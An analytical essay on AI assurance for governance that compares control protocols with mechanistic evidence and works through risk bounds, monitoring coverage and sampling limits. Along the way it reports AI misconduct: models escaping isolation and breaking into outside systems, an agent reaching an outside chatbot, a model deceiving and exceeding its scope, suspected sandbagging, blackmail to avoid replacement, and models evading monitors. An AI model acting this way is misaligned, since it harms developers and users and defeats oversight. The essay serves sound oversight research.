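# Control-based and mechanistic assurance of advanced AI in governance

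## The two kinds of evidence and what each can bound

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated safety claim. Engineers have long had to supply it for aircraft and nuclear plants. Regulators and AI companies are now working out what it should look like for advanced AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that can write software, carry out research and act on a computer with little supervision. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this engineering tradition to AI. They call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will misbehave in a specified way only very rarely, at a stated rate such as once in a million demands.

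A developer can pursue such confidence in two ways. Control-based assurance relies on monitoring, restrictions and human review to keep harm unlikely even if the model has bad aims. In mechanistic assurance, the developer tries to show, partly by examining the model's internal computations, that the model has or lacks some property that matters for safety. Researchers worry most about a hidden objective, which is a goal that a model pursues but does not show in ordinary use or testing.

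Whichever route the developer takes, someone outside the company must decide whether to believe the result, and recent experience suggests that this can be hard. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a risk report, its periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk that its models pose. The company concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about model use with too small a sample and too few response options, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence from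 elsewhere, including its own evaluations.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a claim in this position fragile, meaning that either an independent party cannot reproduce the check or the evidence does not support the inference the developer draws from it. A fragile claim may still be true, which makes it awkward for a regulator.

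The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), led to a different disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evaluators had extensive non-public data for that review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which they assessed the risk of misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) using only the company's internal version of the report.

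### Safety cases, protocols and properties

A developer can set out its evidence in a safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safety cases for frontier AI* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets them, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope lists the conditions under which all of this holds. The system counts as unsafe until the case convinces the reviewer. Scope matters because a sound argument about a model under constant monitoring gives a regulator little ground for judging the same model without monitoring.

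Nobody has settled how low the risk should be. Buhl and colleagues give the example of keeping the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.1% over a deployment window, the period for which the system may operate before someone must reassess it. For a one-year window, the two figures differ by a factor of ten thousand, although both concern disasters with deaths in the thousands. Both are examples, and a regulator would have to choose its own figure.

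The deployment protocol is the set of conditions under which a model runs: monitoring, containment, permissions, human review and the means to stop it. For models used internally, Anthropic describes automated monitoring of activity records after the fact, sandboxes that confine the model, classifiers that block some actions, and reviews of proposed code changes. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure, and uses "oversight" for governance and for review after the event. Anthropic's list includes both. Checking logs a day later may stop a slow or reversible harm but cannot undo an irreversible one, so Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

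A model property is a fact about the trained model that stays the same across deployments until someone retrains the model. Examples are "has no hidden objective" and "reliably refuses to help with biological weapons." The second is much easier to check, because an outsider can decide case by case whether the model refused. The verification pilot that Seth and Sankarapu propose would admit only claims that can be decided in this way.

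The most common way to learn about a model is behavioural evaluation, which judges it only by its outputs and actions. Mechanistic work looks at what happens between input and output. A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers set during training, which then stay fixed and are the same for every user. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for one input, so they change with every prompt.

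To build a linear probe, a researcher records activations on many examples where a concept is present and many where it is absent, such as deceptive and honest answers. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of those activations that scores high on one group and low on the other. If the probe also separates new examples, the activations carry information about the concept. The model might not use that information, and activation patching tests whether it does. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the activations at a chosen site from one run into the other, and watches the output. Suppose the model refuses a dangerous request and answers a harmless one. If copying activations from the harmless run into the dangerous one stops the refusal, that site helps cause it.

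### Two conditional bounds

Seth and Sankarapu respond to the objection that control protocols make internal evidence unnecessary. They argue that control evidence bounds risk provided that a deployment protocol holds, and mechanistic evidence does so provided that the model has a certain property. They conclude that the two address different questions and that regulators should treat them as joint lines of work.

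Others had drawn similar distinctions before. Clymer and colleagues separate control arguments, that AI systems cannot cause a catastrophe given the measures in place, from trustworthiness arguments, that the systems could cause one but will not because they robustly behave as intended. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast a "dependability" perspective, which means surrounding an AI component with simpler guards and trusting it as little as possible, with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which means seeking assurance of the component itself. They see a spectrum between the two, depending on how much the overall argument relies on the AI's own good behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu's version has the advantage of naming the condition on which each argument depends, so both can be written as inequalities.

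Take the protocol first. Let *a* be the highest probability of harm while the protocol holds. Harm under a working protocol then adds at most *a* to the total. If the protocol fails, the developer may have no idea what follows, so the cautious course is to treat harm as certain, and this adds at most the probability of failure:

P(harm) ≤ *a* + P(the protocol fails)

The same reasoning applies to a property. If *b* is the highest probability of harm when the model has the property, then:

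P(harm) ≤ *b* + P(the model lacks the property)

The numbers in these two examples are invented for illustration. Suppose the probability of harm is at most 0.001 under a working protocol, and the protocol has a 0.02 chance of failing during the deployment window. The bound on the probability of harm is then 0.021. Now suppose the probability of harm is at most 0.002 if the model has the property, and there is a 0.05 chance that it does not. The bound is then 0.052. In both cases, more than nine-tenths of the bound comes from the chance that the condition is false. The table shows the effect of making harm ten times less likely while the condition is true, and of halving the chance that the condition is false.

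| Argument | Bound at the start | Harm under the condition cut tenfold | Chance that the condition is false halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0.021 | 0.0201 | 0.011 |
| Property | 0.052 | 0.0502 | 0.027 |

With these numbers, a developer that spent a year improving its monitors might barely lower the protocol bound. Even a protocol that worked perfectly while in force would leave the bound at 0.02, twenty times the 0.1% threshold from Clymer and colleagues, until someone showed that the protocol fails to stay in force in fewer than one in a thousand windows. Most of the regulator's work is therefore to check the condition, which is that the protocol will stay in force or that the model really has the property.

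A lapse in monitoring does not always end in disaster, so the bounds may be too pessimistic. The inequality can allow for this. If only one protocol failure in ten led to harm, the bound in the example would drop from 0.021 to 0.003. But the developer would need evidence about the model to support the one-in-ten figure, because it depends on what the model would do without supervision. Combining the two kinds of evidence takes a further calculation, because the protocol and the property can fail together.

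In a control argument, as Clymer and colleagues describe it, the developer assumes that some models and users will pursue the best strategy for catastrophe available to them. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists such strategies and tries to show that none succeeds against the measures in place. The resulting figure, *a*, does not depend on the model's aims, but it does depend on the model's abilities, so a developer cannot apply it to a more capable successor without new tests. The figure *b* has to cover both honest mistakes and help given to malicious users, because a model without any hidden objective can still do either.

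The developer and regulator also need to agree in advance on which harms count under *a* and which count as protocol failure, or some routes to harm may be left out of both terms of the sum. Harm counts under *a* if a model gets an attack past a monitor that is running as intended, but the protocol has failed if an engineer switches the monitor off or the model disables it.

The two conditions also involve different kinds of uncertainty. A protocol that holds today can fail later, so its chance of failure grows with the length of the window. If the chance of failure is 0.02 each year and the years are independent, the chance over five years is close to 0.1. By contrast, a given set of weights either has the property or does not, and the 0.05 in the example measures the regulator's doubt. For conventional software, Bloomfield and Rushby likewise treat engineers' 95% confidence in their assurance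 work as leaving a 5% chance that the system contains faults.

That prior confidence lets the same amount of testing support a much stronger prediction. With no other information, Bloomfield and Rushby write, *n* hours of operation without failure give only about even odds of another *n* hours without failure. With 95% confidence that the system is free of faults, the same *n* hours make another 10*n* likely. Testing alone would take about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to support the failure rates that commercial aviation requires. This reasoning has two requirements that are hard to meet for advanced AI. Engineers must understand the design well enough to justify the 95% confidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present, so they focus on guards. The future must also resemble the past, which would not hold for a model that behaves differently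 when it recognises a test.

### One tool can serve either claim

The inequalities differ in the claim that the developer makes. The same instrument can support either claim, so the evidence can't be sorted by instrument, with monitors on the control side and probes on the mechanistic side.

A probe for deception is a good example. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which linear probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. A developer could run such a probe continuously on a deployed model and send every alarm to a human reviewer. The probe would then be part of the protocol, and the 1–5% of deceptive responses it missed would count towards *a*. If the 1% false-positive rate carried over to ordinary use, the probe would raise 10,000 false alarms for every million honest responses, and the regulator would want to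 know who reviews them and what happens if the reviewers fall behind.

The developer could instead run the same probe on a set of test scenarios before release, find no sign of deception, and offer this as evidence that the model is not deceptive. This would not require staff to review outputs. The regulator would then need to know whether the probe would have responded to a form of deception unlike the examples its builders used. A low average miss rate does little to settle this, since the model might have the one kind of deception that the probe misses.

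Red-teaming can also serve both purposes. Red-teamers can test the protocol by attacking the whole monitored system, or test the model by attacking it on its own.

A claim about a property can also rest on more than internal evidence. In its August report, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, knowledge of the training processes, and an alignment assessment. It makes a separate and weaker claim about its safeguards, which is that if such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Judging by the wording, Anthropic has more confidence in the model than in its ability to contain a pervasively misaligned one. A reviewer with limited time would do well to start with the claim about the model.

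### What behavioural tests leave open

Behavioural evaluation takes fewer resources than either route and needs no access to a model's internals, but it can settle only some claims about a model's properties. Seth and Sankarapu consider it sufficient to set bounds on bias and robustness, and to show that a model has a capability, since a single success proves it. They consider it insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective or tendency to deceive, because a model that hides such a property during testing can produce the same results as one that never had it.

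How much a pass lowers the property bound, if at all, depends on how often a model with a hidden objective would fail the tests. Suppose the regulator starts with the 5% doubt from the example above, and a model without a hidden objective always passes. If a model with one would also always pass, a pass changes nothing, so the doubt stays at 5% and the bound at 0.052. If it would fail half the time, a pass lowers the doubt to about 2.6%. If it would fail nine times in ten, the doubt falls to about 0.5%. The test results do not include this failure rate, which depends partly on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August assessment that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

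Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a related result about abilities. An evaluator can grade only the distinctions they can perceive. A model that perceives all of these and more can work out which cases look alike to the evaluator and answer as though it saw no difference either. A model that perceives fewer cannot pretend to perceive more, because it must give the same answer to two questions it cannot tell apart, and an evaluator who can tell them apart will notice. Tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's ability to tell cases apart, but not an upper bound. An evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, however hard they press the model.

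The theorem covers what a model can distinguish but not its objectives, and it assumes that the model can compute the imitation, which real models may do badly. The same point holds for objectives without a theorem, because an evaluator who sees only outputs must give the same verdict on identical outputs. Mahran concludes that a safety case that relies only on behavioural evaluation to argue that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated with the tests.

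Tests can also miss a property that a model is not trying to hide. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five small language models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the response. One model left out clear risks, one argued against its own shutdown, and the others were lazy, sycophantic or inclined to harmful quick fixes. Each had a control model without the hidden behaviour. The researchers tried ten prompting attacks on every model, five that planted text at the start of the model's answer to steer what followed and five that asked the model to play a character other than an assistant. They collected 100 responses per attack and had another language model judge them. The trained models and the controls showed the behaviours at indistinguishable rates.

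None of the ten attacks reproduced the trigger. Telling the model that its answers would be sent out without review would presumably have revealed the behaviour at once, but an auditor of a real model does not know which circumstance to try.

Kane and colleagues did tell the models apart by another method. They trained each one briefly on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, changing only a small share of its parameters, often 3–10%. Models that already had the behaviour in hidden form picked it up faster than their controls. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with public weights, sometimes pretends to have run code, but only on rare prompts. Training 5% of its adjustable parameters produced 64% of the level of this behaviour that full training did. The corresponding figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs,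 neither of which an extensive search had ever found in the model.

This technique falls between the usual categories because the auditor changes the model's weights but reads only its outputs. In principle, the auditor could do this through a company's finetuning service, without seeing the model's internals. The auditor must suspect a particular behaviour and write examples of it, although examples on a related topic were enough in a further experiment on seven other models. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the technique with other auditing methods under realistic conditions.

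## The case for verifying how a model is deployed

An auditor who searches a model for a hidden objective needs some idea of what to search for, and may miss an objective they did not anticipate. With control-based assurance, a regulator can set the conditions under which the model may run and check that the developer keeps to them, without knowing the model's aims. Conditions strong enough to contain a model that is trying to cause harm will also contain one whose aims are unknown.

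Verifying deployment gives an inspector questions with definite answers. A developer and a regulator who disagree about whether a monitor was running on a particular afternoon can check the same log, whereas specialists with full access to a model may still disagree about whether it has a hidden objective. Lapses in deployment are also easier to fix. A developer can switch a monitor back on and review the sessions it missed, but may have to retrain a model found to have a hidden objective.

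Regulators in other industries are used to such conditions. Clymer and colleagues cite an aviation standard that requires an aircraft's navigation system to estimate its position to within ten nautical miles at a specified reliability. They call this a hard standard and recommend that AI regulators turn parts of the safety case into hard standards wherever they can. They also want auditors to keep checking after approval and to revoke a certificate immediately if new evidence undermines the case. Approval would expire at the end of the deployment window regardless, much as certificates in the nuclear industry come up for renewal. The comparison with aviation is limited because an AI model, unlike a navigation system, may perform better when someone is inspecting it.

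The idea has some support from people who have worked in the industry. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

A safety case holds only for a stated context of use, so it can already include operating conditions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that governments consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future regulation. That use requires a description of the context precise enough for an inspector to notice when it changes.

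### What a protocol contains

A regulator could draft such conditions from two documents that OpenAI published in autumn 2026. The company had tightened its safeguards after its research models escaped isolation in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The earlier document, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dates from September 28. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

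OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, covers research, deployment to staff, and release to outside users. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026, in Japanese) describes the safeguards at each stage in detail. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

The table gives an example rule for each part of a protocol and the record an inspector would ask for. The 30-minute and 35-second limits come from OpenAI, and the rest of the wording is illustrative.

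| Condition | Example of a rule | Record that would show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Training environments have no route to the internet | Network configuration history, connection logs, and results of attempts to break out |
| Permissions | Each agent has only the files, tools and accounts that its task needs | Dated list of access grants, compared with the log of what the agent used |
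| Monitoring coverage | The monitor reads every session in which a model uses tools | Number of sessions run, matched against number monitored |
| Human review | Staff pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false | Times of alert, first response and decision, with the reviewer's reasons |
| Time to stop | Model output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order | Time of the order and of the last output, for real stops and for drills |
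| Incident reporting | The developer reports every breach, whether or not it caused harm | Internal incident register, matched against reports received |

To contain its frontier models, OpenAI trains them offline behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model can access, a virtual machine separates the work from the host computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes controls designed so that a single compromise would not by itself give access to the internet. An inspector can test this kind of design one barrier at a time.

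Configuration records would not be enough, though. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its containment. The findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. An inspector who had only compared the configuration with the rule might have approved the containment. A full history of such tests is more useful, including each weakness, the date of its repair and the result of the retest.

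Permissions change most when a model leaves the research environment. Staff who try out a new model in their everyday work may give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, so a regulator would have good reason to require a new approval at that point. OpenAI has also been cutting back standing privileges, meaning access that stays open between tasks. An inspector should look for these in the list of granted permissions, because an unused privilege does not appear in the log of an agent's actions.

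OpenAI's history shows why a rule on monitoring coverage needs careful wording. In March 2026 the company said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored, according to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review by miclchen. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other model runs that used tools. Both statements can be true, because the March figure was only about coding agents. A regulator that asked for "99.9% coverage" without saying what the percentage was of could have received a truthful but misleading answer. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of frontier models with tools. It estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so a developer short of capacity would have a motive to monitor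 less.

Even full coverage shows only that the monitor read every session. In March OpenAI said it could not confidently estimate how much its monitor missed in open-ended real-world traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current traffic. The regulator would need the results of these tests and audits to estimate *a*, the highest probability of harm while the protocol holds. Gaps in coverage belong in the other term of the inequality, the probability that the protocol fails.

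The rule on human review must specify what the reviewer has to do. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜, in Chinese) reports that under the September guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. But a reviewer can acknowledge an alert and let the work continue. Under OpenAI's stricter August rule for the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

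The guidelines also provide for human review of the safety case. Another team member writes a dissent report, in which they look for weaknesses in the case and separately assess the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and each can veto the run. An inspector could read the dissent, the response and the leaders' decisions to see whether the criticism had changed anything. OpenAI was still implementing these measures in September, so the inspector would first have to establish which were in force.

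OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research workload in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how the stop works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. When that job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay, which comes from temporary storage of earlier permission checks. If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. The stop works even if researchers have not built one into their own programs.

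The 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the job. On September 20, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job did not stop for another two and a half hours. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would have shortened that response by less than half of one percent. The regulator should therefore limit the whole interval from event to stop, and require a timestamp at each step.

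The September case still supports the claim that a developer can see and correct a lapse. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent layers. If a developer made a comparable discovery about a model's aims, it would have no such obvious way to fix the problem.

OpenAI keeps a good deal of discretion over incident reporting. It investigates any breach of a safeguard, whether or not harm followed, but discloses the breach only where that is possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and if people disagree, an internal safety advisory group decides. A regulator would probably prefer a list of reportable events and a deadline. It could then compare the reports it received with the incident register and with the original transcripts, which the September guidelines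 require OpenAI to store in a form nobody can alter.

### Inspecting a sample of sessions

Suppose an inspector draws 300 sessions at random from a deployment, checks each against the protocol and finds no lapse. If the true lapse rate is *p*, the probability of this result is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

The probability that the sample contains no lapses falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01 and is even lower when *p* is higher, so the inspector can state with 95% confidence that the lapse rate is at most about 1%.

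Over 10 million sessions, however, a rate of 1% amounts to 100,000 lapses. A large developer can easily reach that volume. OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of records of agents' work in five months, as miclchen notes. The limit is inversely proportional to the sample size, so to lower it to 100 lapses, the inspector would have to check about 300,000 sessions and find no lapses.

The regulator also cannot use the 1% as the chance that the protocol fails. The chance of failure applies to the whole deployment window, but the sample gives a rate per session. Even one lapse per million sessions would mean about ten lapses in 10 million. The developer would still have to show that such lapses are too brief to matter, or that another safeguard covers them.

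Lapses are unlikely to occur at random. If they cluster, the 1% limit remains valid as long as the inspector draws at random from all sessions, but it becomes much less informative. Suppose one team runs its agents on its own equipment without a monitor and accounts for 10,000 of the 10 million sessions. The overall lapse rate is then only 0.1%, and a sample of 300 would miss the team about 74% of the time, even though the monitoring condition has failed completely for that team. This could well happen in practice, since the coding traffic outside OpenAI's monitoring in March came mainly from custom-built or local setups.

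A model that could choose when to evade the protocol would be even harder to catch. If it did so in 100 of the 10 million sessions, the sample would have about a 0.3% chance of including even one of them. Evasion in 100 well-chosen sessions could also do far more harm than 100,000 brief faults in a logging system, because the harm depends on what happens in those sessions.

Sampling cannot reveal some lapses. An inspector who samples the monitor's own log will never see unmonitored sessions. The inspector will also mark a session as clean if the model got past the monitor but the record looks normal. The result of the inspection applies only to the period sampled, so it offers little assurance after the developer rebuilds its network or introduces a more capable model.

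Regulators can avoid some of these problems by checking some things in full instead of sampling. Software can check coverage by comparing the full list of sessions with the full list of monitored ones, whether there are 300 entries or 10 million. Control Room connects every research workload, so its list of jobs might be used to check the monitor's log. The inspector could then spend time on matters that need judgement, such as whether reviewers had good reasons for closing alerts, and take extra samples from unusual setups and from the days around an outage.

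### What the protocol assumes about the model

All of this assumes that the model cannot defeat the protocol. Perfect records are of little use if the model can alter them, deceive the reviewer or get past the monitor. Clymer and colleagues make this assumption an explicit step in their control argument. It is a claim about the model, so a regulator who verifies how the model is deployed still has to judge the model itself.

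Defenders of the approach can accept this and reply that the claim concerns what the model can do, which is easier to test than its aims. A control argument already assumes the worst about intent, so the red team can test the measures without knowing what the model's aims are. The claim is also fairly narrow, and a single successful attack would disprove it. It covers only the harm a model can cause under these particular restrictions, so the model may still be capable of great harm elsewhere.

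The reply is convincing when the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as the model. Clymer and colleagues admit this could be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy. The model might also conceal an ability during the tests, as in Mahran's theorem. Developers can respond by training the model to do the task being tested, but they then need reason to believe that such training reliably brings out the ability.

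Using its strongest models as attackers helps OpenAI with the first of these difficulties, because the red team is then more likely to keep pace with the models OpenAI has to contain. It helps less with the second, because a model with a hidden objective might not report every weakness it found. The developer would therefore want human attackers and other models to look for them too.

A protocol can become stricter as a model's abilities grow. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety framework. It then extended mandatory monitoring from Astra's training and evaluation to all of its tool use. A regulator could build the same step into a licence, so that a worrying capability result would trigger tighter conditions even without evidence that the model has bad aims.

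The approach suits training better than later stages. During training, when OpenAI has little assurance that a model will behave as intended, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. But a model has to leave isolation before staff or customers can use it for ordinary work. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI puts more weight on the model's alignment once that happens. An inspector could still check permissions, monitoring and incident reports then, but the safety case would also need evidence about the model itself.

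## The case for establishing what the model itself is like

A developer that deploys a model outside an isolated environment gives up some control over where it runs and what it can access. The model's weights are the same in a research cluster, an office or a customer's data centre, so evidence about the model still applies. If a regulator had good grounds to believe that a model had no hidden objective, a monitoring outage or a careless grant of permissions would not weaken those grounds.

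A working protocol can also hide a change in the model. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, asked several versions of OpenAI's model for help in evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With OpenAI's full safeguards in place, every version refused every request. SecureBio also ran the test with the separate biological classifiers switched off, so that only the model's own training could stop it from helping. Earlier models still refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused just 2.1%.

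An inspector who tested the model only with its classifiers on would have seen a refusal rate of 100% and no sign of a change. But a developer may turn classifiers off for trusted customers, and attackers may find ways past them, so SecureBio considers refusal by the model itself an important extra layer of protection. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

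Evidence about a model stops applying once someone retrains it. OpenAI also gave SecureBio a version with no biological safeguards in the model or around it, which scored 69.8% on the same task. A thief able to retrain the stolen weights might produce something similar, so a finding that the original model refuses would offer little protection. The thief would have less reason to add a hidden objective, so evidence about whether the original model has one would keep more of its value.

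Some safety claims are about the model itself. For example, no record of a protocol's operation could confirm that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu illustrate the point with tests in which models resort to blackmail. In one simulation, a model with access to company email learns that the company is about to replace it and that an executive is having an affair, and it attempts blackmail. In a separate experiment, Francesca Gomez found that escalation controls substantially reduced the rate of blackmail. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls help, but argue that the underlying tendency remains and that nobody knows where in the model it lies.

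Another argument is that monitoring costs grow with use, whereas a finding about a model's weights does not have to be established again until the developer changes them.

### A release stopped by findings about the model

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra based on a judgement about the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting what it had done.

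Both failings matter more when a model works with little supervision, as OpenAI had built this one to do. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help.

OpenAI could have tried to release the model with closer monitoring and fewer permissions. It chose not to, which is consistent with the priorities it had described for GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI as calling the model's underlying alignment the "main lever" for avoiding harm from misalignment, with monitoring of the model's written reasoning as an additional layer. OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. A regulator that asked for evidence about the model would therefore be asking about something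 that one of the largest developers already uses to decide releases.

The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been behavioural, however. Both evaluations concerned what the model did, and none of the three news reports mentions evidence from its internals. The alignment chapter in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, for example during coding tasks or when a search tool is broken. A developer can find deception that a model displays in a test without examining its internals.

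The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, is harder to assess. If a successor does better on the same two evaluations, the regulator still has to ask whether training removed the tendency to deceive or taught the model not to show it in similar tests.

### Claims that tests can and cannot settle

Seth and Sankarapu developed their idea of fragile assurance for this sort of question. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support the inference to the claim.

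The same results can support one claim well and leave another fragile. If an outside laboratory reruns 10,000 test prompts and the model again answers them all honestly, the results are good evidence that the model is honest on similar prompts. The claim that it has no tendency to deceive would still be fragile, because the model might have recognised the prompts as tests.

Giving outside evaluators more access, which critics might say would settle these questions, would fix the first defect. But more behavioural access would leave the second in place, and Seth and Sankarapu point out that the access companies now grant voluntarily is overwhelmingly behavioural.

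They divide claims as follows. The examples are illustrative.

| Claim | Example | Behavioural evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or robustness | Error rates differ by at most two points between groups of patients | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Presence of a capability | The model can find a certain kind of software flaw | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Absence of a hidden objective | The model is not pursuing a goal that it conceals | Insufficient | Needed |
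| Absence of deception | The model does not deliberately mislead its users | Insufficient | Needed |

Seth and Sankarapu hold that work on model internals is needed but too immature to close the gap on its own. Their table has no row for the absence of a dangerous capability, which a regulator is likely to ask about, but elsewhere they list limits on catastrophic capability among the claims that behavioural tests cannot support. They read 21 governance instruments as showing that regulators increasingly presume such claims can be verified.

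Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. Transformer also quotes someone who works on monitoring at OpenAI as "very worried" that the model was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it did not like. The good score does not rule this out, because a model could pass the cheating test and still deliberately underperform on other tasks.

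One objection is that aviation and medicine manage well with tests and safety cases. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this approach works for many claims about AI. But for claims that something is absent, they reply that engineers in those industries know more about how their products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions those products will face. The reply seems right for a general-purpose model, because its users can give it tasks that no tester thought of.

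### One claim through the pilot

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which outside evaluators would check internal evidence as well as behaviour. The pilot has six elements, labelled P1 to P6. Their example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.

Under P1, the claim must be that the model reliably does a certain thing in a certain context. The verifier must be able to decide whether the model did this on test cases that the verifier controls and the developer has not used. For the refusal claim, the verifier might write 1,000 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless biology questions, with rules for what counts as a refusal.

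Those rules would need to be written carefully. In some of SecureBio's tests, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra replaced a dangerous sequence with a harmless one and went on helping. This reduced the direct risk, but SecureBio warned that the advice could still transfer to harmful sequences. The claim must also specify whether the classifiers are on. Every version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested refused every request to evade screening when the classifiers were on, but only the updated version did when they were off.

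Under P2, the developer supplies ordinary refusal rates and three lines of internal evidence:

- A linear probe predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt is one that should lead to a refusal.
- An activation-patching experiment identifies components whose removal, known as ablation, makes the refusal rate fall below a threshold.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the probe's signal, or the group of components, emerged during that training. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, which produces a base model, and safety training comes later.

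Under P3, the verifier or another independent body sets minimum results, or floors, before the evaluation begins. The developer and verifier may agree on stricter floors but not weaker ones, so the developer cannot bargain the standard down.

The probe must reach an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of at least 0.95. A probe gives each prompt a score, and the user chooses a cut-off above which a score raises an alarm. Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous prompts but raises more false alarms. The curve plots the share of dangerous prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe at 0.95 ranks 19 of every 20 such pairs correctly.

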